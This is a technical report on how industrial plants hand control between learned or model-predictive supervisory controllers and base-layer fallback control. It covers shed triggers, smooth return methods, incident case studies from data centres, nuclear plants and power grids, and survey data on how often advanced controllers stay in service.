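A separate project at another company in the same group planned an automatic trigger. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency describes a system by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks that sends operating values directly to a plant. The system is required to report "this is an unknown field" when conditions are outside its training range, and to rarely mistake such conditions for familiar ones. A DCS could shed the controller when it receives that message, though the agency's summary gives only the requirements, not the results.

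### The missing shed counts

| Deployment | Automatic trigger | What takes over | How learned control returns | Published number of sheds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Violation of a safety constraint | A neutral state; the site's rules if an operator exits | Unpublished | None |
| BCOOLER | Violation beyond a tolerance, or no allowed action | The site's rules | Trane flips a switch, at least after a manual shed | None |
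| ETA factory | Buffer temperature outside its limits | A rule-based supervisor in the PLC | By itself | None |
| ENEOS Materials column | Unpublished | Operators | Unpublished | Zero in the first 35 days, none since |

The only figure in the last column, 35 days without a shed, is weak evidence that sheds are rare. If sheds happen at random at a steady rate, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 12 days (35 divided by 3). Four years without a shed would rule out rates above one every 16 months. ENEOS Materials could probably get the actual number of sheds from its DCS records.

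There is almost no field record for houses. Mulayim and colleagues found that published trials of reinforcement learning in houses totaled only 43 days before their own month-long trial in Indiana.

The newest large deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa uses the same algorithm as on the butadiene column. Several learned controllers together run the unit that removes acid gases, such as carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas with an amine solvent. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. With several controllers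 on one unit, the fallback design also has to specify what the others do when one stops.

### What the official guidance requires

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other US agencies with counterparts from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The voluntary guidance calls for a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and all four deployments in the table have one. The sections on failsafes do not specify timeouts, fallback setpoints or a method of transfer, so a plant could follow the guidance and still have a large bump when control switches.

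CISA goes further than most of these designs by recommending thresholds for dropping the AI when its performance falls too low, as well as when safety is at risk. At the ETA factory, a 2 K threshold for the supply temperature shortfall would have removed the learned policy and kept the rules, which were only 1.1 K short.

CISA's advice to limit active AI control without a human in the loop is harder to follow. The reasoning is sound, since problems can escalate before operators notice them, but a person who approved every action would make 288 decisions a day at Google's five-minute interval and 480 at the ETA factory's three-minute interval. Google's operators had already found this kind of work too burdensome. CISA also suggests a more workable approach, in which a person steps in when the system crosses a safety threshold.

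CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment manually. This matters most on the butadiene column, where manual operation is the fallback. After four years of automatic control, some operators may never have adjusted the two valves through a winter storm. Regular periods of manual operation would keep them in practice but would use some extra steam.

CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems permanent access to the plant. A cloud controller that writes setpoints, like Google's, needs some inbound connection. If a security team closes that connection during a cyberattack, the plant also loses its supervisory controller, possibly while the operators are dealing with other failures. CISA therefore asks plants to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their incident response plans.

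## How is a learned controller put back in charge without a new disturbance?

Engineers can prepare for a shed to base-layer control because the PI controller that takes over has an integral they can set to any value. Many learned policies have no equivalent value to set, so their first request after a return can be far from the setpoint in use. But a return is rarely urgent, so the control system can wait for a good moment and then make the change slowly.

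### Closing the gap

Suppose the fallback has been holding the heater's outlet at a cautious 336 °C with 50% fuel. For these conditions the policy's output is 58%, which would take the outlet to about 358 °C. If the flow controller accepts 58% at once, the outlet starts to warm at 4.4 °C a minute. A decaying bias removes the step:

u = policy(x) + b·e^(−t/T)

Here b is the gap at the moment of return, 50 − 58 = −8 points, and T sets how fast the correction fades. With T = 10 minutes, the first request is 50%, and the correction shrinks to 2.9 points after 10 minutes and 0.4 after 30. If the policy's output stays at 58%, the outlet never warms faster than 1.1 °C a minute. A policy that responds to the outlet temperature will output more than 58% while the outlet is cold, which cancels part of the correction, so the outlet warms somewhat faster.

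Industrial controllers have long had both halves of this formula. ManualsLib's *Single Loop Automatic Operation with Ratio and Bias* describes an "auto bias" that makes up the difference when a loop changes from a local to a remote setpoint. If the active setpoint is 170, the remote one is 200 and the loop multiplies the remote value by 2, the bias becomes 170 − 400 = −230. Fieldbus blocks have a setting for the fading, which National Instruments describes as the time a working bias takes to move to the value the operator has set, which here would be zero.

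The supervisor reads the 50% from RCAS_OUT. According to ManualsLib's *Parameter description*, this value is also used for back-calculation when a signal is limited. The supervisor should therefore recalculate b from the clipped value if the DCS clips a request while the bias is fading. Fuel and air need the same T so that they change together.

The alternative is a move limit measured from the current setpoint, like the one Ali and colleagues describe for hotel valves. At 1 point a minute, the fuel reaches 58% in eight minutes. The two methods differ if the policy's output changes, for example by falling from 58% to 48% five minutes after the return. The bias passes on the whole 10-point drop at once, whereas the move limit takes seven minutes to lower the fuel from 55% to 48%. The move limit is better if a faulty reading caused the drop, but the bias is better if the feed really fell. A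 sensible design uses the bias for the return and keeps a looser move limit in force permanently.

The heater's move limit needs its own logic because the flow controller's rate limit doesn't act on remote setpoints. The rate limit in output blocks that move valves does act on them, according to ManualsLib's *Pr 5350*.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends two controllers. Blending would suit the heater less well than the decaying bias, because the temperature controller's integral would keep pulling the outlet back to 336 °C against the policy. The decaying bias needs only the last setpoint, so the temperature controller can return to output tracking immediately.

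### Policies with memory

Some policies carry information from one step to the next, and this information goes stale during a shed. A recurrent network has a hidden state, a set of numbers that summarizes recent measurements. Other controllers rely on a state estimator, which infers unmeasured quantities such as the heating value of the fuel gas.

How to set the starting value of the hidden state is still partly an open question. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes a "burn-in" used in training, in which the network builds up its hidden state by first processing part of a recorded sequence. According to the paper, it is unclear how to do the same when the network is acting without its store of training data. This is easier in a plant because the DCS records data continuously, so the policy can run in shadow mode on live data until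 its hidden state reflects present conditions. To find out how long that takes, an engineer can start two copies from different hidden states, feed both the same data and wait until their requests agree.

During the warm-up, the policy must receive the actions actually applied to the plant. If the estimator instead receives the policy's own rejected requests, it calculates with 58% fuel while the heater burns 50%, and the model predicts an outlet temperature of 358 °C when it is actually 336 °C. To account for the difference, the estimator lowers its estimate of the gas's heating value by 14%, and the policy then requests 67% fuel to reach 358 °C. The gas is in fact normal, so when the policy returns to control, the outlet heads for about 383 °C and, without a bias or a move limit, passes the 360 °C limit in under four minutes.

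The same mistake affects policies that take their previous action as an input, a common way to keep moves small. If that input holds the rejected 58%, a policy trained to move by at most 2 points a minute will request between 56% and 60%, however long the plant stays at 50%. The problem is worse for a policy that outputs changes and adds each one to its own last request, because the total can wind up like the integral of an idle PI controller. Overwriting the stored action with RCAS_OUT at every step fixes both. The first request is then within one normal move of the current setpoint, and no bias is needed.

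In shadow mode, the policy receives data from a plant that another controller is running, and its training may never have included that controller's pattern of actions. Designers can prepare for this by starting some training episodes with the base layer in charge.

### Conditions for return

The control system should put the learned controller back in charge only when the cause of the fallback has gone, the data have been sound for a set time, and the plant is inside the range of the training data.

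Restarting the software or reloading an older policy doesn't satisfy the first condition. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that restoring an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. If a sticking air damper caused the heater's shed, the policy will keep failing until somebody frees the damper.

The set time in the second condition filters out brief recoveries. *ELEVATE* (2026), which develops controllers for a four-legged robot, uses the same principle on a much shorter time scale. After climbing down from a wall, the robot can return to its walking controller only after its tilt has stayed at or below 0.2 radians and every joint has stayed slower than 1 radian per second for 0.3 seconds. The software logs rejected requests and keeps the current controller.

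A hold time that is too strict can delay a sound controller's return for hours. If a network loses 1% of the minute-by-minute writes at random, waiting for 15 minutes without a loss takes about 16 minutes on average, but waiting for three hours without a loss takes about eight and a half hours. A long hold should therefore allow an isolated loss.

The third condition can keep the plant in fallback indefinitely. If the policy's training data covered outlet temperatures from 345 to 358 °C, a heater that falls back to 336 °C will never meet the condition by itself. Either the operator first uses the temperature controller to raise the outlet to 345 °C, or the designers include the fallback setpoints in the training.

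Once the conditions hold, the return can be automatic, as at the ETA factory, or wait for a person, as BCOOLER did after a manual shed. The early Simplex designs were latched. In those, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, recount, an unrecoverable action disabled the advanced controller until somebody re-enabled it by hand. The better choice depends on whether the control system can verify for itself that the cause has gone. For the heater, this would be a reasonable division:

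| Cause of the shed | Evidence that it has gone | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link or late writes | Writes on time for 15 minutes | Automatic |
| Brief gap in a critical measurement | Reading sound for 15 minutes | Automatic |
| Failed instrument | Repair and a comparison with a second measurement | Latched |
| Conditions unlike the training data | Novelty score well below the shed threshold for 30 minutes | Automatic |
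| Repeated clipped requests or a broken limit | An engineer's explanation | Latched |
| Operator's decision | Operator's decision | Latched |

Even the rows that allow automatic return need a limit, such as a latch after the third shed in a day, because a fault that keeps coming back has not been resolved.

### Chattering

Chattering is rapid switching back and forth between two controllers. Setting different thresholds for leaving and returning to the learned controller stops chattering when measurement noise is the cause, but not when the policy itself keeps steering the process toward the limit.

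Suppose the control system sheds the learned controller at 356 °C. The learned controller always runs 58% fuel, which leads to 358 °C, and the base layer runs 55%, which leads to 350 °C. If the learned controller returns at 355 °C, the five-minute heater model gives about 21 sheds an hour. If it returns at 351 °C, there are still four an hour. A minimum stay of one hour in fallback reduces this to about 22 a day, which causes little valve wear, but a controller that is shed that often is plainly not working.

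Requiring a minimum stay in the trusted controller can also reduce performance. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) set this minimum for a delivery robot by simulating its trusted controller from 11,907 starting positions in the safe region, on 100 random paths each, and taking the longest settling time, 12.45 seconds. On a simulated square track, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed 1.38 metres from the path, past the 1-metre limit. Switching between the two controllers kept the robot within 0.71 metres of the path at 0.49 m/s. The trusted controller alone was just as fast and stayed closer to the path, so the learned controller brought no benefit on this track. On a gently curving track, switching between the two was as fast as using the learned controller alone.

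Jäger and colleagues dropped the timer in their 2026 design, which returns control once the robot is in a small region well inside the safe one. Adding a margin, so that control returned only at 80% or 90% of the small region's boundary value, had no systematic effect, probably because the two regions were already far apart. Testing the robot's actual state also works better than a timer when the model is wrong. No recovery took longer than 4.5 seconds in their idealized simulations, but the average was 12.7 seconds with one setting on the real robot, so a timer set from those simulations would have expired too early.

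Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, address the policy that keeps causing sheds. They give each state a score V, which is zero at the robot's goal. Their monitor judges an action after the robot has carried it out, so a bad action can raise V by up to Δ before the fallback takes over. The fallback then keeps control, for at least a minimum time, until it has lowered V by δ, which must be larger than Δ. Each cycle of shed and return therefore makes net progress of at least δ − Δ, and the number of sheds cannot exceed

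1 + V_max/(δ − Δ)

With V_max = 100, Δ = 2 and δ = 7, there can be at most 21 sheds before the robot arrives.

In 20 simulated runs, this rule cut returns from about 40 per run to 16. The robot reached its goal in all 20 runs with the rule and in 18 without it. This is weak evidence that the rule improves performance, because the supervisor's stopping rule ended the two unsuccessful runs, and either controller alone reached the goal every time. On a real 6,000 kg robot, 24 trials produced eight sheds, and the learned controller returned after each one. The proof depends on conditions that Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not verify for that machine. It also assumes that the task ends. A heater runs for years, and each new disturbance raises V again, so a plant could use the rule, but the bound on the number of sheds would not apply.

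### Testing and retraining the policy before it returns

The rules so far check the plant but not what the learned controller will do once it is back in charge. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, adds that test. While the fallback is in control, a simulator runs the learned controller and the plant forward from the present state, for ten steps in two of the three case studies. The learned controller returns only if it would not trigger another switch to the fallback in that time.

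Their third case, a simulated rover among obstacles, uses a simpler rule based on distance. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake, and the monitor sheds the policy when the nearest obstacle would be closer than 0.41 metres. The policy returns only when that distance reaches 0.81 metres, which rules out another shed for the next four steps. Neither rule affects safety, because the monitor keeps checking every action after the policy returns.

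Neural Simplex also retrains the policy during the shed. The policy runs in shadow mode, and the simulator works out what each of its proposed actions would have done. If an action would have left the recoverable region, the training program gives it a large penalty. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starts, and 456 of the runs included a shed. They then tested the policy without the fallback from 1,000 starts:

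| Policy | Runs that would have caused a shed | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 |
| After 3 million further steps of ordinary training instead | 78 | 879 |

Retraining worked better than ordinary training because it concentrated on the states where the policy had failed. Average reward did not improve throughout, and after 20,000 updates it was slightly below its starting value. In a simulated insulin pump, the fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600, though Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the initial policy.

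These were all simulations, and the policy was trained on an exact copy of the simulated plant. A real plant's simulator is only approximate, and its errors may have caused the shed. The ETA factory's policy, for example, beat rule-based control in simulation but did worse in the factory.

A retrained policy may have lost abilities that the old one had. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) allows updates only between episodes and requires each to preserve the successes of the controller in service, including skills from earlier updates. *Who Improves the Robot?* adds that a change to the policy, the monitor or the backup controller requires checking detection errors, response delays and the chance of recovery together. For the heater, engineers could replay past disturbances in simulation and admit the new policy only if it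 handles all those the old policy handled. A recurrent policy also needs a fresh warm-up, because the old network's hidden state is not valid for the new one.

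## When has falling back caused the trouble, or come too late?

The best-documented incidents come from conventional control systems, because learned controllers have little public record of failure so far. Incidents happen in much the same way in both. A fault triggers a mode change, the equipment goes to a value an engineer chose long before, and somebody has to notice the change.

### Holding a harmful value

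In Control, John Rezabek describes a heater that was burning refinery fuel gas during a plant startup. The gas varied from nearly natural gas to a mixture much richer in ethane, propane and hydrogen, so the same flow could give very different amounts of heat. When the measured temperature went off the top of its scale, the temperature loop shed to manual by default and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the change of mode during the busy startup, and the heater nearly burned.

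The same sequence on the example heater shows how much hotter the outlet can get after a shed. Suppose the temperature controller has the gentler tuning used at the start (0.4% of fuel range per degree and an integral time of 10 minutes) and the gas suddenly becomes 30% richer. If the controller stays in automatic, the outlet peaks at about 365 °C after five minutes and then comes back down. If the thermometer's scale ends at 360 °C and the controller sheds there, it has by then cut the fuel only from 55% to 50.6%. With the fuel held at that value, the outlet rises to about 380 °C and stays there.

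Holding the last output was a sensible default for a failed thermocouple, which often sends a reading at the top of the scale. A controller that acted on that reading would cut the fuel for no reason. But real overheating also sends the reading to the top of the scale, and the design held the output then too, which is about the worst response short of adding fuel.

Rezabek's fix is the "use uncertain as good" option, which keeps the loop in automatic while the sensor still reads accurately. He is less confident that plants will apply it, because the engineers who knew these settings have often retired and network specialists may now maintain the control system. A second thermometer would also help, since the loop could then hold the fuel only when the two readings disagreed.

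This was a base-layer loop with no supervisor, but the same objection applies to a supervisor's last setpoint. Sheds tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the last value is least likely to be right. The example heater is in much the same position when a learned controller that writes its fuel setpoint sheds to Auto.

### When the fallback needs the part that failed

On 23 August 2019, servers at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) site in Tokyo began to overheat at 12:36 local time. Serverworks' *2019年8月23日 13時頃に発生した AWS東京リージョンの障害に関してのご報告[第3報]* (2019), a report to customers by a Japanese partner of AWS, reprints Amazon's own account:

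1. The system that controlled and optimized the cooling ran on several computers, so that one could take over from another. Just before the incident it was removing one of them from the group.
2. During such a change, the computer taking over exchanges information with other control systems and with the chillers and temperature sensors. A bug in a supplier's code made these exchanges excessive, and the control system stopped responding.
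3. The cooling units were designed to go to maximum cooling until the control system recovered. Most did, but in a small part of the site they shut down.
4. Operators tried "purge" mode, which bypasses the control system and blows the hot air out. It failed in the same area. The temperature rose until servers switched themselves off.
5. Operators had lost most of their view of the equipment along with the control system, so they had to check and reset the affected units by hand. They then found that the PLCs running some of the air handlers had also stopped responding.

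The hung PLCs blocked both maximum cooling and purge. Cooling returned at 15:21, after the operators had reset them. Amazon published this account while it was still investigating the bug with its suppliers, so it doesn't cover exactly how the PLCs hung. The most likely cause seems to be a flood of messages from the control system.

Amazon's status message, reproduced in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*, describes the cooling systems that failed as redundant. The site had several control computers, an automatic fallback and a manual one, but both fallbacks needed a working PLC. If each had failed independently one time in a hundred, both would have failed together one time in 10,000, but because they shared the PLC, both failed whenever it did.

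Amazon quickly disabled the failover mode that had triggered the bug and trained operators to recognize the fault and reset the system before customers noticed. It also began changing the air handlers so that purge would bypass the PLCs entirely, as it already did in the newest data centres. The last change matters most because it also protects against undiscovered bugs.

An ordinary test might well have missed the problem, because switching off the control computers would have sent the cooling units to maximum, as happened with most of them on the day. The fault appeared when the control system failed noisily and the PLCs failed with it. For the example heater, the equivalent test is to halt the DCS controller that runs the flow loop and see what the fuel valve does. If the valve's response depends on that same controller, the valve needs its own fault state.

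Backup power failed in a similar way at an AWS site in Sydney in June 2016. According to AWS, severe weather cut the supply from a regional substation, and the voltage sagged in an unusual way. The switch that should have isolated the site from the grid was too slow for that kind of failure, so the stored energy meant to carry the servers drained into the grid.

A second copy of the controller is weak protection against a software fault. Grid operators use automatic generation control (AGC), a supervisory controller that continually adjusts power plants' output to match supply to demand. *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020), a report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes an unnamed operator with two fully redundant control centres. During a weekly software update, a critical AGC task aborted at one centre and, four minutes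 later, at the other. The cause was one modified line of code. Until the operator fixed it, the system could not set generation schedules or calculate the imbalance between supply and demand.

NERC advises running a changed control centre in parallel, long enough to see that nothing has gone wrong, before putting it in control or changing the other centre. The same rule suits a learned controller with a standby copy. If both copies receive a retrained policy on the same night, the standby protects against a computer failure but not against a bad policy.

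Automatic failover can also hinder recovery. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* lists a 2016 case in which configuration settings did this by making a grid control system fail over to its backup servers several times in a row. In a 2022 case, a flaw in antivirus software locked up production servers. The flaw had not appeared on test servers because they handled far less file traffic.

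### Many loops moving at once

At the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California, one fault sent many control loops to their fallback values together. An integrated control system sent demand signals to the feedwater and steam valves. It lost its electrical supply at 4:14 a.m. on 26 December 1985, with the plant at 76% power. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Precursor Description Sheet*, the single failure responsible was a faulty power-supply monitor, which opened two switches.

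In its notice to other plants, NRC reports that the demand signals then went to the middle of their range "as designed". The main feedwater valves closed to 50%, and several sets of steam and auxiliary feedwater valves moved to their half-way positions at the same time. The plant owner's report, *Description and Resolution of Issues Regarding the December 26 1985 Reactor Trip*, adds that the main feedwater pumps slowed to minimum speed.

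Feedwater carries heat away from the reactor, so suddenly losing it raised the reactor coolant's pressure until the reactor tripped. A tripped reactor produces little heat, and this one produced even less than usual because the plant had just returned from a two-day outage. But the steam valves were still half open and the auxiliary feedwater pumps had started automatically, so the coolant then lost heat much too fast. According to the abstract of *Loss of integrated control system power and overcooling transient at Rancho Seco*, the rapid cooling continued until power returned to the control system, 26 minutes after it was lost.

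Together, the half-open valve positions suited neither a reactor at 76% power nor one that had just tripped, though half open may have looked like a cautious compromise for each valve on its own. The example heater has the same weakness. Suppose its feed normally runs at 90% of range and its fuel at 55%, and one fault sends both setpoints to 50%. The cut in fuel looks safe, but the feed drops much further, so with the temperature controller disconnected, the outlet rises toward about 445 °C.

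The plant owner's report covers the control system's power supplies. It also describes new controls, independent of the integrated system, for the auxiliary feedwater valves, the atmospheric dump valves and the turbine bypass valves. With these controls, the failure of one power supply can no longer move all of the valves.

The type of signal also contributed. The valves received zero volts, a valid demand for the middle position, so a dead controller and a working one calling for 50% sent the same signal. The 4–20 milliamp signals that Rezabek describes avoid this, because a dead wire carries no current and anything much below 4 milliamps counts as bad. Similarly, if a crashed supervisor leaves a zero in its output, the DCS should not accept zero as a setpoint.

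### Bad data that nobody recognised

Rancho Seco had already had a related incident on 20 March 1978, when a dropped light bulb cut the power to a group of instruments. The integrated control system was still working, but it received false inputs and responded by closing the feedwater control valves. Severe overcooling followed. NRC reviewers concluded that the incident could have led to core damage without any additional failures if it had gone slightly differently. They considered that weakness fixed by the orders that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The 1985 incident began differently, when the control system lost its own power.

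In 1978 the right response to the lost instruments would have been to stop using the controller that depended on them. The European grid had the same problem in January 2019, for far longer. A load-frequency controller is the European equivalent of AGC. It works on an error of roughly this form:

error = (P − P_s) + K·(f − 50)

P is the area's measured power export, P_s is the scheduled export, f is the grid frequency in hertz, and K converts frequency into megawatts. If a power plant fails and the true export falls from 1,000 to 700 MW, P falls too, and the controller calls for more generation. If P is stuck at 1,000 MW, the only remaining sign is a slight fall in frequency across the whole continent.

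ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), from the association of European grid operators, dates the fault to 13:25 on 9 January, when the measurements on four lines between Austria and the area of the German operator TenneT froze. The load-frequency controllers for that area and for Germany as a whole kept using the frozen values. The frequency ran an average of 0.03 Hz low until 11 January. On the evening of 10 January, the usual dip at the change of the hour, when plants move to new schedules, lowered it further. According to Gridradar's *Frequency of continental UCTE grid drops to 49,8 Hz* (2019), it fell to 49.80 Hz at 21:02, almost 32 hours after the measurements had frozen.

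The industry disagreed about which event mattered more. In an early statement, ENTSO-E (2019) said that TenneT had corrected the faulty measurement but that the fault could not explain the drop. Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, called the frozen measurements the actual cause. It objected that the final report's main recommendation concerned the hourly dips, which pointed to the market.

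The average deviation of 0.03 Hz is only 15% of the 0.2 Hz drop, so the frozen measurements alone would not have brought the frequency close to 49.80 Hz. Without them, though, the evening dip would probably have stopped at about 49.83 Hz, and there would have been no deviation lasting days. The long deviation matters more for fallback design, because a controller ran on frozen measurements for more than a day and nothing removed them.

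A check for frozen values would have been easy here, since the flow on a busy power line hardly ever stays the same for twenty readings in a row. According to ENTSO-E, the grid operators' fixes include best practice for detecting frozen measurements in load-frequency control, data quality tests, and comparisons between data sources. Each cross-border line has an operator at each end, so a second measurement should usually be available.

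NERC's guide describes two related cases from North America. In 2022, after engineers installed a new network model, the software that estimates the state of the grid kept producing solutions from measurements that had stopped updating. An estimate made from old data looks normal unless it includes the age of its measurements. In 2023, a routine quarterly model update contained a translation error, and AGC sent invalid setpoints to the power plants. The operator discovered the problem through an abnormal imbalance between supply and demand. A limit on the setpoints at each plant might have caught the error, but input checks could not have, because the fault was in the model.

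### When people have to make the switch

Some fallbacks require a person to go to the machine. On 30 August 2023, a sag in the utility's voltage tripped some of the cooling units at a Microsoft data centre in Australia. According to Control, staff had to restart five chillers by hand. The night team was too small and the emergency procedure was slow, so the temperature kept rising, and customers had trouble with Microsoft's cloud services until 1 September.

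The delay grows with the number of machines that stop together. If one person needs 15 minutes to reach and restart each chiller, the last of five is out for 75 minutes. Three people would still need 30 minutes to restart all five. A manual fallback that passes its test on one loop can therefore fail when a whole group of loops sheds, which a supervisor's failure tends to cause.

Manual fallback can also fail when staff can't reach the equipment. In June 2021, a control system failure at an AWS site in Frankfurt disabled several air handlers, as Petri reports from Amazon's status messages. Amazon's operators would normally have restored the cooling manually before the failure affected any servers, but a fire suppression system went off inside the affected area. According to Data Center Dynamics, this kept staff out while servers shut themselves down. Customers had connection problems for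 more than three hours.

In other cases people are present and alert but have no switch that works. NERC's guide describes a North American grid operator whose dispatch software produced bad instructions in 2017 after a conflict during a normal data transfer. Its staff recognised the bad instructions and blocked some, but they could not block or override others, so generation fell and the frequency was off its target for almost 20 minutes. The base layer needs its own switch for rejecting a supervisor's values, because a cancel button inside the supervisor's software can fail along with the rest of it. Operators can try the switch on every loop during a planned test to find any loops where it does not work.

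In these incidents, there were too few people, or they were shut out or had no working switch. Hesitation is harder to document, because an operator who waits ten minutes before switching off a controller they doubt leaves little trace unless something breaks.

### Why so little is public

Companies publish their failures when they have to. AWS commits to a public summary when an event affects customers broadly and significantly. Its list had 18 summaries for 2011 to 2025, and only the one on Tokyo is about cooling. The Frankfurt incident isn't on the list, although it stopped servers for hours. When AWS servers in Virginia overheated in May 2026 and knocked the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offline, The Stack (2026) used the seven-year-old Tokyo incident to explain how such failures escalate. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted at the time that Amazon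 had not yet said why the cooling fell behind.

The nuclear industry publishes more because its regulator investigates. After the 1985 incident at Rancho Seco, the NRC set up a special team and published its full report. Near misses could still stay hidden. After Three Mile Island, reviewers who analysed the dropped light bulb incident called it a "newly-discovered close call", so it had gone largely unnoticed for at least a year.

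Ordinary plants have weaker reasons to publish. A shed that goes slightly wrong and harms nobody usually leaves only a few lines in an alarm log, and a company that wrote it up would reveal a weakness to customers, insurers and possibly attackers. Rezabek's account names neither the plant nor the year, and NERC's reports leave out the companies' names, which is probably why these accounts were published.

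The published cases are therefore a biased sample, which can show how a fallback fails but not how often. Most of the Tokyo cooling units switched to maximum cooling correctly that day, but the public knows this only because the other units failed to do so.

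## How often are supervisory controllers switched off, and what do needless sheds cost?

Incident reports cover the few sheds that go badly. Plants mostly track the ordinary ones through the service factor, the share of available time a supervisory controller is switched on and in use. Nearly all the published figures are for MPC, which industry usually calls advanced process control (APC). Typical service factors range from 77% to over 90%, but some of the same literature reports that most of these controllers fail within about three years.

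### One controller, five service factors

Suppose an MPC program adjusts eight setpoints on a refinery unit. In a 720-hour month, the unit is shut down for 20 hours, and the controller is on for 665 of the other 700. Operators keep two loops out of its control all month. They also clamp two more by moving the upper and lower limits so close together that the controller can't change the setpoint.

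| What the plant counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on, out of the hours the unit ran | 665/700 | 95% |
| Hours on, out of all the hours in the month | 665/720 | 92% |
| Hours on, times the share of loops connected | 95% × 6/8 | 71% |
| Hours on, times the share of loops free to move | 95% × 4/8 | 48% |
| Hours on, times the share of the savings that the free loops bring | 95% × 30% | 29% |

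The 30% in the last row is an assumption, but a plausible one if the feed rate is among the clamped loops.

The first row gives the usual definition. Kern warns in Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* that a controller can stay on while performing very badly. The patent *Performance monitoring of advanced process control systems* instead divides the number of variables the controller is manipulating by the number available. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008), Patwardhan and McIntyre of the software supplier Matrikon prefer "effective utilization", which is close to the definition in the fourth row.

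Clamping costs money because many MPC programs choose their targets with a linear program, whose best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. With eight setpoints, a corner is normally a point where eight limits meet. If operators have fixed four of the setpoints, the controller can push the plant against only four real limits. A clamped setpoint earns nothing, as the consultant Mark Darby told McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive Control*. He said this of any setpoint stuck at its limit, which is too strong when the limit belongs to the equipment, since a fan at full speed may be at its optimum.

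Average service factors can be as misleading as the definitions behind them, as *APC KPI Aggregation* warns for olefins plants. If nine small controllers run 98% of the time and one large one runs 40%, the average is 92%. If the large one brings half the savings, the average weighted by savings is 69%. A service factor also doesn't show how often a controller sheds. A controller that sheds 14 times a day for two minutes still has a service factor of 98%, although control transfers to or from the base layer 28 times a day.

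### What the surveys found

The most quoted figures for average uptime come from a 2002 trade article, which gave 86% from a survey noted by Shell and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. David Shook, also of Matrikon, repeated them in 2006 in Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, but gave no sample size for either. Darby said in 2013 that many MPC controllers were on more than 90% of the time. Aspen Technology's *Chevron achieves faster controller recovery after unit turnarounds*, a supplier's case study, claims 100% uptime. Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing*, also from a supplier, cites McKinsey for the claim that in some industrial companies fewer than 10% of installed systems are "activated or properly optimised".

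Shook also describes what happens after commissioning:

- 25% of applications fail within months.
- 40% fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
- 25% keep delivering reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring.
- 10% deliver increasing benefits, with support and online monitoring.

Shook gives no source or sample for these shares, and Matrikon sold the kind of monitoring that distinguishes the best group. Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally write in *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (Control, 2020) that about 65% of projects without regular model maintenance are turned off in their second and third years. This is probably not independent evidence, because they cite Shook, along with a private communication and a 2008 consultancy report, and 65% is the sum of Shook's 25% and 40%. However, Shook's first group failed within months, and the shares covered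 all applications, not just neglected ones. An Oklahoma State University dissertation, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, gives a reported APC lifespan of 18 to 48 months, on process units that last 20 to 30 years.

High service factors and high failure rates can both be true. If 65 of 100 controllers have been abandoned and the other 35 run 90% of the time, a survey of controllers still in use would find an average service factor of 90%, while a survey of all 100 would find about 32%.

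The decay also depends on the process. In *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success* (McMillan and Weiner, 2013), Dennis Cima, a manager at Chevron, said that models for sulphur plants last ten years and that those for hydrogen plants had hardly changed in 15. Catalytic crackers, which break heavy oil into lighter products, need more frequent model updates because their feedstocks and products change.

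### Why people switch them off

The best list of reasons for lost performance is in *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time* (Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira, 2013), which draws on the plastics maker Braskem's experience with 11 polymer production lines at seven sites. The list covers instruments, models, tuning, computers, networks, training and management, but it doesn't include how often each was the cause.

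Instrument faults remove the controller's inputs. Faults in the base layer are harder to see because an MPC model includes the behaviour of the loops below it, so a technician who retunes a flow loop can make the model wrong without touching the MPC program. Shook cites studies in which 40% to 80% of a plant's ordinary loops could be significantly improved. Changes in the process itself, such as a fouled heat exchanger, can also make the model wrong.

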